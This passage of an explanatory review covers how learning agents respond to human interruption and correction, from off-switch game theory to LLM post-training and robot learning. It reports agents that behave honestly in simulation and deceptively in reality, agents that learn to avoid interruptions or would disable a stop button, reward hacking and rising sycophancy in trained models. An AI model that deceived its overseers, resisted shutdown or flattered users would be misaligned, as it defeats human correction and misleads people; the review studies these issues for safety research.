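| Evolution strategies | Works honestly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | Yes | No |

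Evolution strategies try out many versions of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward, however they achieve it. Here that led to deceptive behaviour in all 100 training runs. Q-learning did much worse because the supervisor kept aborting its attempts, but Langlois and Everitt consider its behaviour arguably preferable because it exposes the flaw in the reward. The off-switch results were less uniform, as some Safe Sarsa runs switched back and forth between strategies, probably because the learning rate stayed fixed.

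The whisky column shows the drawback of neutrality. Q-learning values each situation as if the agent will act perfectly from then on, so it ignores both the operator and the agent's own future stumbling. Designers can get both tasks right by recording the executed action for interruptions and the intended action for drunken stumbling, but they have to know in advance which disturbance is which. This remedy also fails when the override depends on the agent's policy in other states, as in the simulated check. None of these experiments involved agents built on language models, so they are at best indirect evidence about how such agents respond to interruption.

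### When another agent's interruptions matter

An agent can also learn from interruptions of another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes the controls to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob never touches his controls. Bob's car gets a small penalty for following too closely, but it arrives sooner when Adam doesn't brake, so it learns to tailgate. Adam can still take the controls, but he is now too afraid of a collision to brake, even on snow.

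This problem remains even if each car runs a safely interruptible algorithm, because each car's surroundings include the other car. The original definition of safe interruptibility also fits this case poorly, since the best policy for one car depends on what the other does. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require that, at each learning step, the probability of each possible update, given the current value estimates, state and action, does not depend on how often operators interrupt. The agents must also still explore everything.

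Q-learning meets this requirement if every agent observes all the others' actions and learns values for combinations of actions, but not if each agent observes only its own. Suppose two agents each get a reward of 1 when they choose the same action, A or B. The second agent prefers B but picks at random 20% of the time, so it chooses A 10% of the time. If an operator intervenes on half the steps and forces it to choose B, that falls to 5%. The first agent's average reward for choosing A then halves, and nothing it observes shows that the interruptions are the cause.

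El Mhamdi and colleagues tell all the agents whenever an operator has interrupted any of them, and leave those steps out of learning. This is safe if the decision to interrupt depends only on the state and the chosen actions. It would bias learning if the operator interrupted after seeing the outcome. For example, if someone interrupted every time a car began to skid, deleting those steps would leave a record in which cars never skid. Their proofs cover learners that store their values in tables. The researchers expect that neural networks might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into.

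### A robot that has a reason to defer

Safe interruptibility makes the stop button irrelevant to what the agent learns. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats a press of the button as information about what the human wants.

In their game, a robot wants to maximise a human's utility U but isn't sure what it is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

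Δ = E[h(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U, and h(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of utility U.

Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. A human who never errs would allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6, and Δ, its advantage over acting at once, is 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

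People make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, waiting is worth

0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e

This is more than 0.2 only if e is below 40%. In general, if the robot thinks the action is more likely good than bad, it should wait only if the human errs less often than the robot expects to be wrong. At 90% confidence, the human's error rate can be up to 10%, and at 100% it must be zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because only the car can determine what it should do.

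The kind of mistake the human makes matters as well as the number. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human whose choices follow the same curve as the Bradley-Terry formula, so errors become rarer as the stakes rise. With a rationality parameter β of 1, the human errs 27% of the time when the action is worth +1 or −1, but only 5% of the time when it is worth +3 or −3. (A higher β here means a more rational human; their paper reverses the scale, so zero means perfectly rational.) This model may be reasonable for a competent adult who is sometimes careless, but it is too optimistic for someone who does not understand the situation, like the toddler, or who sees the danger too late.

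Later analyses reach similar conclusions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the game so that the robot can also be unsure what kind of human it faces. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves, for several models of imperfect rationality, that a robot facing a fallible human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't enough, because in the example above, a robot that is only 60% sure still acts at once if the human errs 45% of the time.

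A robot normally grows more confident as it learns, and so defers less to the human. That may be fine if its confidence is justified, but an overconfident robot can act when it should wait. Suppose the robot believes an action is good with probability 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot expects 0.9 from acting and 0.85 from waiting, so it acts. In fact acting is worth 0.2 and waiting 0.5, so the robot bypasses the human's judgement when it would have helped most. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* also assumes that robot and human share the same starting beliefs and both know it, which the paper describes as unlikely in practice.

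### Why a penalty undoes neutrality

Blocking and RLIF both turn an intervention into a penalty, while safe interruptibility requires that interventions not affect what the agent learns, so the same signal can't do both. This is an inference from the definitions, not an experimental result, although Langlois and Everitt come close to saying this when they observe that an algorithm either accounts for interventions or doesn't.

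Suppose the delivery robot's system records the executed actions, so that Q-learning ignores interruptions, but also copies RLIF and gives a reward of −1 for the action just before each interruption. If the operator steps in half the time after the robot enters the corridor, entering carries an average penalty of 0.5. The direct route is then worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the robot takes the detour. If it could disable the stop button for a penalty of 0.1, the direct route would be worth 0.9, and disabling the button would be its best plan. Orseau and Armstrong's proof still holds, but it assumes that the reward describes the task correctly, and here the reward gives the agent a reason to avoid interruptions.

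Designers could provide two controls, one for "that was wrong" and one for "stop for now", and attach a penalty only to the first. This depends on people choosing the right control in a hurry, and somebody who hits the stop button in alarm may well mean both. The agent also still has a reason to avoid triggering the first control. A penalty for blocked actions can teach the agent not to propose them, but the agent can avoid the penalty equally well by proposing them where the overseer won't notice.

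The agent can also learn from the person's choice without putting it into the reward. HG-DAgger does this by copying corrections, and Frye and Feige do it with comparisons. The agent then has no penalty to plan around. But copying does not discourage the mistake that led to the takeover, as with the jammed plug. A penalty does discourage it, but the same value updates would also teach the agent to press a button that keeps the operator away.

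## Demonstrations followed by comparisons in games and language models

An agent trained by copying rarely outperforms its demonstrator, and an untrained agent learns little from comparisons because both clips in each pair show random play. Training on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards should fix both problems, since the demonstrations bring the agent to situations worth judging and the comparisons then allow it to improve beyond the demonstrator's level.

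In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested demonstrations followed by comparisons on nine Atari games, with the score hidden from the agent. They also wanted to save human time, since they estimated that comparisons convey only a few hundred bits per hour. At their rate of 750 labels an hour, the 6,800 labels in their largest set take about nine hours. The demonstrations took 12 to 84 minutes of play per game.

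### From cloning to alternating practice and labels

The training runs in this order:

1. An expert game tester plays three to nine episodes.
2. The agent learns to copy them, using the large-margin loss from DQfD. The rest of DQfD's loss is active too, but the reward model is still untrained and supplies only small random rewards.
3. The agent plays, and the system cuts 500 pairs of clips at random from its play, each clip 1.7 seconds long. The annotator labels the pairs.
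4. In some runs, the system adds 1,000 labels without asking anyone. It pairs each clip from step 3 with a random clip from the demonstrations and marks the demonstration as better.
5. The reward model trains on all the labels, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
6. The agent trains on the demonstrations a second time. DQfD's value estimates need a reward for every demonstrated step, and the reward model can now provide one.
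7. Practice and labelling alternate for 500 rounds. In each round the agent plays 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed. The annotator then labels clips from that play, and the reward model trains on every label collected so far.

Labelling tapers off, from about 50 labels per round at the start to about 5 at the end on the full schedule. Even 6,800 labels cover less than 1% of the 50 million steps the agent plays.

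The replay buffer stores transitions without rewards, and the current reward model scores each transition whenever the agent samples it. If the model once gave a transition +0.05 and new labels have since lowered that to −0.02, the agent learns from −0.02 the next time it samples that transition. A correction from the annotator therefore changes what the agent learns from its old play as well as its new play.

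### What each layer added

In most runs, a program with access to the game's score, rather than a person, labelled the comparisons. According to the abstract, demonstrations plus comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, but according to the results section, they did so in every game except Private Eye. The counts may differ because they assume different numbers of comparisons, since the discussion section gives the figure of seven for runs with about 1,000.

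Agents trained only on comparisons made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where an agent must explore for a long time before it scores. In Hero, extra labels didn't help unless the agent also had demonstrations. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels outscored one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly, and half of them worked about as well as the full set.

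Ibarz and colleagues claim strictly superhuman play in two games, Pong and Enduro. In Pong, the tester lost by 8 points on average and the agent won by 19. In the other games, the agent could have outscored the tester but mostly didn't. With all the labels, including the automatic ones, it scored below the tester's average in six of the nine games, often by a wide margin. It scored about 3,000 to the tester's 33,000 in Montezuma's Revenge, and about 14,000 to 89,000 in Qbert. The learned reward only partly explains these gaps, since DQfD trained on the true score also fell far short of the tester in both games.

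### Where a layer did harm

Each layer also hurt performance in at least one game. In Enduro, the tester played rather poorly, averaging 641 points. An agent with comparisons alone reached about 1,600, while one with demonstrations and automatic labels reached about 1,200. A likely cause of the lower score is the large-margin loss, which keeps favouring the tester's actions. When Ibarz and colleagues phased out that loss, the Enduro score rose, but performance fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the demonstrations.

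In Private Eye, adding comparisons made the agent much worse than plain imitation, which is hard to beat in this game even for a learner that sees the true score. Rewards are so rare that most pairs of clips are ties. The reward model probably learned little from them, yet the agent was still trained to maximize the reward that model predicted. Automatic labels fixed this, presumably because each one marks one clip as better. With them the agent scored about 52,000, more than DQfD scored with the true score available.

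The same automatic labels hurt in Breakout. They always rank the tester's clips above the agent's early clips, but the tester averaged only 38 points and never used the game's best trick, tunnelling through the wall so the ball bounces around behind it. If the agent's clip shows it clearing three bricks and the tester's shows a missed ball, the automatic label is wrong. On the full schedule, these labels outnumber the annotator's first 500 by two to one, though they make up 13% of the final total.

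These results come from three runs per setting and generally show what perfectly informed labels can achieve. Runs with human annotators did clearly worse in three games.

### The same order in language models

A language model that has only been pretrained continues text in the style of its training data, so it may answer a question with more questions. Training on demonstrations teaches it to give helpful answers, and training on comparisons then refines those answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied these two steps in this order to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

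About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them by supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning on text. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, so the set contains between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Most of the ranked answers came from models trained on the demonstrations, so the demonstrations determined what the contractors judged, much as with the first clips in the Atari protocol. A reward model was trained on the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the fine-tuned model to increase its predicted reward on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

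Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning did better than GPT-3 with the special prompt, and adding reinforcement learning improved the results further. Contractors who had produced none of the training data showed similar preferences. But the experiment didn't include a version of GPT-3 trained on comparisons without demonstrations first, so it couldn't show whether the demonstrations were necessary.

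### A penalty that keeps the demonstrations in force

In the last stage, Ouyang and colleagues maximise

E[r(x, y) − κ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] + w E[log π(z)]

The first average runs over prompts x and the answers y that the current policy π gives, and r is the reward model's score. The reference policy π_ref is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The second average runs over passages z of pretraining text, and w sets its weight. (The paper writes β for κ and γ for w.)

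Suppose κ is 0.5, and the policy gives an answer a probability of 20% where the reference policy gave it 1%. The penalty subtracted from the answer's predicted reward is 0.5 × log 20 ≈ 1.5. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

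The penalty matters most for answers that the demonstrations made very unlikely. The reference policy might give some strange answer once in a million times, and the reward model might score that answer 2 points above every other, perhaps mistakenly. With κ at 0.5, the best policy multiplies the answer's odds by e⁴, or about 55, and still gives it once in 18,000 times. With κ at 0.1, the factor is e²⁰, and the policy gives the strange answer 99.8% of the time. With a large enough penalty, the comparisons can therefore only reorder answers that the fine-tuned model might plausibly have given.

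DQfD's large-margin loss has a similar purpose to the penalty, but it acts only in states that the demonstrator visited. The penalty applies to every answer the policy gives, including answers to prompts that no contractor saw. On those prompts, it ties the policy to the fine-tuned model's prediction of what a contractor would have written, which may be wrong. Choosing κ therefore poses the same dilemma as in Enduro and Montezuma's Revenge. A high value preserves the demonstrators' weaknesses along with their strengths, while a low one lets the policy drift towards answers that the reward model misjudges.

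The second term, w E[log π(z)], continues training the model on pretraining text, because reinforcement learning had made it worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. This recovered most of the lost performance without making the answers less popular with the contractors.

### How present pipelines order the stages

Training for recent language models adds a third signal, a reward from a program that checks the model's output. The program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. Published pipelines use this signal at different stages, and some leave out the preferences.

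The openly documented Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models keep the older order, with supervised fine-tuning first, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning with checked rewards. A fault introduced in the preference stage can survive the last stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled in the preference stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. This isn't surprising, since rewards for correct sums don't discourage flattery.

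*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the reverse arrangement. Supervised fine-tuning is followed by three stages of reinforcement learning almost entirely on problems whose answers can be checked, and a fourth stage adds rewards for chat and style. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training without any preferences. Every prompt in the reinforcement learning data has a clear programmatic check, so the model's developers saw no need for a reward model whose noise could swamp the signal. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, skipping preferences is common for models that reason or act as agents on checkable tasks.

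Demonstrations can also come late in training. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model that went through preference optimization first and had two short rounds of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, to steady it before a final run. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, suggests judging an order of training stages by whether it addresses what currently limits the model. For example, preference training reshapes behaviour that the model can already produce, so it is poorly suited to a model that never produces a good answer. This criterion seems more useful than any fixed sequence, but none of these reports compares different orders with everything else held equal.

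*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest from the InstructGPT recipe. Its developers train more than ten specialist models, each by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and merge them into one student by minimising

L(π) = Σ wᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

Here πᵢ is a specialist and wᵢ is its weight. The penalty towards the reference policy uses the same kind of divergence, but here the divergence is the whole objective and the specialists are the references. The method also resembles DAgger, with trained models in place of the human expert, because the student generates the text and is trained towards how the specialists would have continued it.

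The human share of these signals has shrunk. For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek-V4 judges its own answers against written criteria, and its developers say they need only a minimal set of human annotations. Half of the 250,000 single-turn preference pairs for Olmo 3 came from a heuristic and half from a GPT model's judgements. These pipelines still have a layer called "preferences", but often no person compared the two answers.

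### Training without the demonstration stage

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes what happened when it removed the demonstrations. Its R1-Zero model went directly from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards only for correct answers and the required format. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and each answer's advantage depends on how it compares with the rest of the group:

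Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the correct ones have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, no answer scores higher than the others, so the model learns nothing from the question. Removing the demonstrations is therefore feasible only for a model that sometimes succeeds without them. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance per answer would learn nothing from 98% of its questions, roughly like an untrained agent in Montezuma's Revenge. DeepSeek's pretrained model started much higher, at 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and reached 77.9%.

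R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek then built R1 from the same pretrained model, this time using demonstrations. Training began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, a larger round of supervised fine-tuning, and more reinforcement learning. The table gives percentages after each stage. The instruction test is IFEval, and the preference test is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model chooses between answers.

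| Model | AIME 2024 | Following instructions | Preference test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, no demonstrations | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after the first demonstrations | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after the second supervised stage | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 had not yet had any reinforcement learning when it scored 59.0, so the drop may not mean that the demonstrations did harm. The third row is a fairer comparison with R1-Zero, and it shows a small loss in mathematics and a large gain in following instructions. Part of the loss may come from an added reward for sticking to one language. The gap was wider on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where R1-Zero scored 88.1% and even the finished R1 scored only 78.8%. This fits DeepSeek's view that human solutions can hold a model back by leaving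 out steps such as checking one's work.

DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. The preference score still rose from 62.1 to 87.6 during that stage. However, language models judged both the responses behind that score and the 66,000 pairs behind the helpfulness reward, so the increase may partly reflect biases that the models share and people don't.

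DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, or about 25 times during R1-Zero's training. Penalizing divergence from a reference that is updated this way limits how fast the policy changes, but no longer ties it to demonstrations or any other fixed point.

The claim that R1-Zero used no demonstrations also needs a qualification. DeepSeek acknowledges that the pretraining text contained many worked solutions, and that some of the web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero had in effect seen many demonstrations during pretraining rather than in a separate stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) addresses this with an open version of the experiment. Its developers publish the pretraining data and remove overlaps between it and the problems used for reinforcement learning, so that others can study how much the pretraining contributes.

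In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with a trillion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning alone took it to 84.2% on the 2026 AIME, but its reasoning grew long and repetitive, and training became unstable. To fix this, they brought back the demonstration stage, using the model's own solutions as demonstrations. They picked the shortest correct solutions, cut the redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them. The score rose to 88.1%, and to 92.5% after more reinforcement learning.

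In this work, the penalty also helped keep training stable. When Tang and colleagues removed it in a smaller model's first stage, the reward eventually crashed, as small numerical differences between the software that generated the answers and the software that trained on them grew out of control. They dropped the penalty after the fine-tuning on the model's own solutions, and training stayed stable. They call the final results competitive, but seven of the eight other recent models in their comparison scored higher on the 2026 AIME. They also tested only mathematics, where a wrong answer is easy to detect.

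## Demonstrations, corrections and trial and error on robots

A robot makes one attempt at a time, and a bad attempt can break something. It therefore gains more from a person guiding its practice than a language model does, since a model can write 16 answers to a question without harm if most of them are wrong. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) is an early proposal for how that guidance should change as the robot improves.

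### The Cycle-of-Learning

Their model is a human teacher, who shows a pupil something new, steps in while the pupil tries it, and later only comments. The Cycle-of-Learning follows the same pattern in four stages:

1. A person demonstrates the task. The learner clones the demonstrations and also infers a reward function from them.
2. The agent acts, and the person takes over when necessary. The corrections join the demonstrations, and the learner updates both the policy and the reward function. Each takeover also produces a reward signal, based on how much the person intervened, which trains a critic.
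3. The person stops steering and only rates what the agent does. The ratings train the critic and refine the reward function.
4. The agent practises alone, using the learned reward.

The system can move on when performance reaches a set level, or when people can't supply any more data of one kind. It can also compare the advantages of the person's and the agent's actions. If the critic assigns 0.70 to the person's action in some state and 0.75 to the agent's, the agent no longer needs the person there. This comparison depends on the learned reward, so an error in the reward that favours the agent's usual actions would end supervision too early.

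The proposal included no experiments, but two later studies tested parts of it. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2018) tested the first two stages on a simulated drone that had to land within half a metre of the centre of a platform. Four people each trained policies with 4, 8, 12 and 20 episodes. They either demonstrated in every episode, only took over from the policy, or demonstrated in the first half of the episodes and took over in the second half. In all three conditions, the policy learned only by cloning.

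With 20 episodes, the mixture of demonstrations and takeovers landed the drone 90% of the time, against 76% for demonstrations alone, and used 38% fewer recorded human actions. With 8 episodes, the success rates were 75% and 54%. Takeovers alone did worst in both cases because they had to start from a random policy. This comparison is fairer than many because people took part in the same number of episodes in each condition. But the size of the advantage is uncertain, since there were only four participants and the 20-episode results had standard errors of 5.6 and 2.7 points.

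Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, connected the first stage to the last. The learner trains on demonstrations and then practises, and it minimises the same loss in both phases:

L = λ_Q L_Q + λ_A L_A + λ_BC L_BC

L_Q is the critic's squared error. L_A falls as the critic assigns a higher value to the policy's action, and L_BC is the squared distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. Two further terms penalise large network weights. During practice, a quarter of each batch comes from demonstrations.

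On a simulated moon landing, this learner averaged 262 points over training. Reinforcement learning alone averaged 153, and cloning alone scored −49. Cloning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning averaged −57, no better than cloning alone. Removing L_BC from both phases gave −106, with several collapses in performance. Each method had only three runs, but the gaps are large and suggest that demonstrations need to keep influencing the policy after practice begins. Goecks left adding takeovers and ratings to future work. One of the two studies therefore combined demonstrations with takeovers, and the other combined them with reinforcement learning. Both were in simulation, and neither ran the full cycle.

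### HIL-SERL

Luo and colleagues came closer to the full cycle on real robots with HIL-SERL, the system that trained the arms in the USB and RAM examples. It uses no ratings, and its reward comes from a success classifier instead of being inferred from demonstrations. Takeovers and reinforcement learning also happen together instead of in separate stages. After 20 to 30 demonstrations, the arm practises while a person watches, ready to steer it with a 3D mouse, and the learner (RLPD) keeps updating the policy in the background.

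The original demonstrations go into a demonstration buffer, the policy's own actions go into a practice buffer, and corrections go into both. Each batch draws half its transitions from each buffer, so corrections get a lot of weight. Suppose the demonstrations contain 2,500 transitions, and an hour of practice produces 36,000 more, including 3,000 corrections. The demonstration buffer then holds 5,500 transitions. Corrections make up 8% of the practice but 31% of each batch, and the learner samples each one about 7.5 times as often as one of the policy's own transitions.

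HIL-SERL has no cloning term, so the extra weight on corrections doesn't make the learner imitate them. The learner finds out how good a correction was from the classifier's reward. Goecks's learner collapsed without a cloning term, even though it also drew a fixed share of demonstrations. RLPD's layer normalisation, which keeps value estimates within bounds, may prevent the same collapse in HIL-SERL.

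How long the person stays in control also matters. Luo and colleagues used long takeovers at first and shorter ones as the policy improved. They warn against persistently steering the robot all the way to success, because the critic then overestimates values and training can become unstable. They don't explain the overestimation, but a likely cause is that if the person always finishes the insertion, every recording that passes just above the socket ends in a reward. The critic then gets no examples of the policy itself failing from there.

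HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for all but one of them. The exception was threading a timing belt onto pulleys with two arms, which took six hours. (A policy that fails 3% of the time would still pass 100 trials in a row about once in 20 attempts, so "100%" leaves room for occasional failures.)

Luo and colleagues also trained imitation policies for comparison, mostly with HG-DAgger and the same number of episodes, and aimed for a similar number of takeovers per episode. These policies succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. HIL-SERL's reported gain of 101% over them is relative, and equals about 50 percentage points. The gain ranges from 5 points for clipping a cable into place (95% to 100%) to 98 points for the timing belt (2% to 100%). HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6. By the end of training,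 its operators had stopped taking over, while the HG-DAgger policies still needed frequent help.

Luo and colleagues plotted where the arm went during training to see why practice made the RAM policy so reliable. The positions gradually formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot, while the HG-DAgger arm's positions were more scattered. They also added small random changes to the RAM policy's actions and measured how much the estimated value Q varied. This variation grew inside the funnel, which means that the critic had learned where a slightly different movement would ruin the attempt. The plots cover one task, but they fit the idea that practice makes the policy more precise where the task requires it.

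Tests that removed human data showed that takeovers were essential for assembling the car dashboard but unnecessary for flipping an object in a pan. The arm also reached 100% success at whipping a block out of a Jenga tower with 30 demonstrations and no takeovers, since a person can't usefully correct a whip in mid-swing.

But no test removed the demonstrations and kept the takeovers, so the first 20 to 30 demonstrations may add little once a person is ready to take over. Takeovers alone worked poorly in the drone experiment, which is evidence against this, although that learner had no reward to learn from.

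### Lower scores in later papers

Later papers that use HIL-SERL as a baseline report much weaker results for it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it never managed to hang the decorative knot, and it learned at most half as fast as their method, SiLRI. It also failed both of Teegavarapu and colleagues' simulated tasks, and did far worse than GAINS at arranging boxes.

Training time probably explains part of the difference, because a method that improves late will look bad if the test ends early. Teegavarapu and colleagues allowed at most 12,000 steps, which take only 20 minutes if an arm acts ten times a second, while every HIL-SERL task in the original paper had at least an hour of training. The speed comparison with SiLRI doesn't contradict the original results, because a slow learner can still end up succeeding every time.

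The corrections also differed. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' study of eight operators, many takeovers set the task back, and the demonstration buffer gives those takeovers the same extra weight as good corrections. Zhao and colleagues told their operators to demonstrate the whole task again after five failures in a row. When the policy keeps failing, that rule produces the long, successful takeovers that Luo and colleagues warn against. In the box-arranging test, trained policies supplied the corrections instead of people.

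Tuning is harder to measure. Luo and colleagues picked camera positions for each task, cropped the images to the relevant area, and gave the classifier more examples where it made mistakes. A group that only needs a baseline has less reason to tune it this carefully. Luo and colleagues may likewise have tuned their own baselines less carefully than HIL-SERL. HG-DAgger averaged 49.7% in their tests, yet it hung the knot about half the time in the experiment where HIL-SERL never did.

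These methods have mostly done best in the papers that introduced them. Later tests used other tasks, so they don't show that the original scores were wrong, but they make it doubtful that HIL-SERL would reach 100% success on a new task in a couple of hours with an ordinary operator.

### RECAP

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy for each task. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence apply the same combination of demonstrations, corrections and trial and error to a large vision-language-action model. Their method, RECAP, starts from a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, fine-tunes it on demonstrations of one task, and then improves it in rounds of practice. The finished model, π∗0.6, folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles cardboard boxes.

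In each round, the robot attempts the task many times, sometimes with a person taking over, and a person labels every attempt as a success or a failure. Each step costs 1, a success ends the attempt at no further cost, and a failure adds a large penalty. A value function V learns to predict the total from camera images and the written instruction. On an attempt that is going well, V is therefore minus the number of steps left. (In practice the values are scaled to lie between −1 and 0.)

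The advantage of an action compares actual progress with expected progress over the next 50 steps, or one second:

A = V(50 steps later) − V(now) − 50

If V rises from −400 to −330, the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, and A is +20. If V rises only to −390, A is −40.

RECAP then reduces this number to a binary label. If A is above a threshold, the model receives the words "Advantage: positive" along with its instruction, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". It learns to predict the recorded actions, good and bad, given their labels. When the robot is deployed, the model always receives the positive label.

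Suppose that in some state 60 of 100 recorded actions push the plug down and 40 shift it to the right, and that 10% of the pushes and 80% of the shifts have a positive label. That makes 6 pushes and 32 shifts, so a policy asked for a positive action shifts 84% of the time, compared with 40% without a label. Amin and colleagues can sharpen this further with a guidance strength g:

π̂(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) [π(a | positive, s) / π(a | s)]^g

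At g = 1 this gives the same 84%, and at g = 2 it gives 98%. High values of g can make the robot's movements too aggressive. The method also can't choose an action nobody has tried, so it relies on randomness in the policy and on takeovers to find new solutions.

The threshold determines how much of the practice data is labelled positive, usually about 40%. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was reliable but slow, Amin and colleagues lowered the share to about 10%, so that only unusually quick progress counted as positive.

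RECAP doesn't apply this test to corrections. It labels every human action during a takeover as positive, even if the value function would give it an advantage of −40. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts always make good corrections, but they admit that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. The assumption looks risky with less skilled operators, given how often corrections made things worse in Teegavarapu's study. One attempt to avoid this assumption is ROVE, which treats an operator's hesitation as part of the failure.

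### What practice and corrections each contributed

Amin and colleagues measure both the success rate and throughput, the number of successes per hour. The table compares the final models with versions that were trained on task demonstrations but had no practice.

| Task | Autonomous attempts | Attempts with corrections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up by about 50% |
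| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Box assembly | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled after the second round |

Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight, which is better evidence of practical reliability than most laboratory tests.

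The T-shirt result shows that RECAP can improve a policy without corrections. Nobody ran the method both with and without corrections on the other three tasks, so how much corrections contributed there is unknown. The difference between 50% and 100% can't be credited to corrections, because the T-shirt policy already succeeded most of the time and had less room to improve.

There is some indirect evidence that practice produced most of the gain in throughput. If failures fall from 20% to 10%, successes rise by only an eighth, from 80 to 90 per 100 attempts. To double throughput, the robot also has to finish each attempt much faster. Amin and colleagues say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help with exploration, and do little for speed. If that is right, corrections may have helped to halve the failures, while the greater speed came mostly from practice.

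In a further test, the robot started with a T-shirt laid out so that the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues conclude that RECAP can remove a specific fault without any intervention data, but their list of training data for this test includes 658 attempts with corrections alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones, so the test doesn't reliably support that conclusion.

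The evidence for the advantage label itself is stronger. In the T-shirt and shorts task, Amin and colleagues gave the same data to two established methods that use advantages differently. One gives more weight to good actions when imitating, and the other is PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. Both struggled to improve on the version without practice.

### No clear gain at robotic chess

Kripner and Straka tried a similar approach with their simulated chess arm and found that it had almost no effect. They recorded 1,000 attempts by the policy they had trained on 1,000 demonstrations. They then trained new policies on both the demonstrations and the attempts, and tested each policy in 1,000 trials with the king up to 8 mm off-centre.

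| Training data and method | Success |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 29.9% |
| Successful attempts added, without labels | 32.9% |
| All attempts added, labelled by a value function | 30.0% |
| All attempts added, labelled by outcome | 29.8% |
| Coached attempts added, labelled as in RECAP | 34.7% |
| Successful coached attempts added, without labels | 28.9% |

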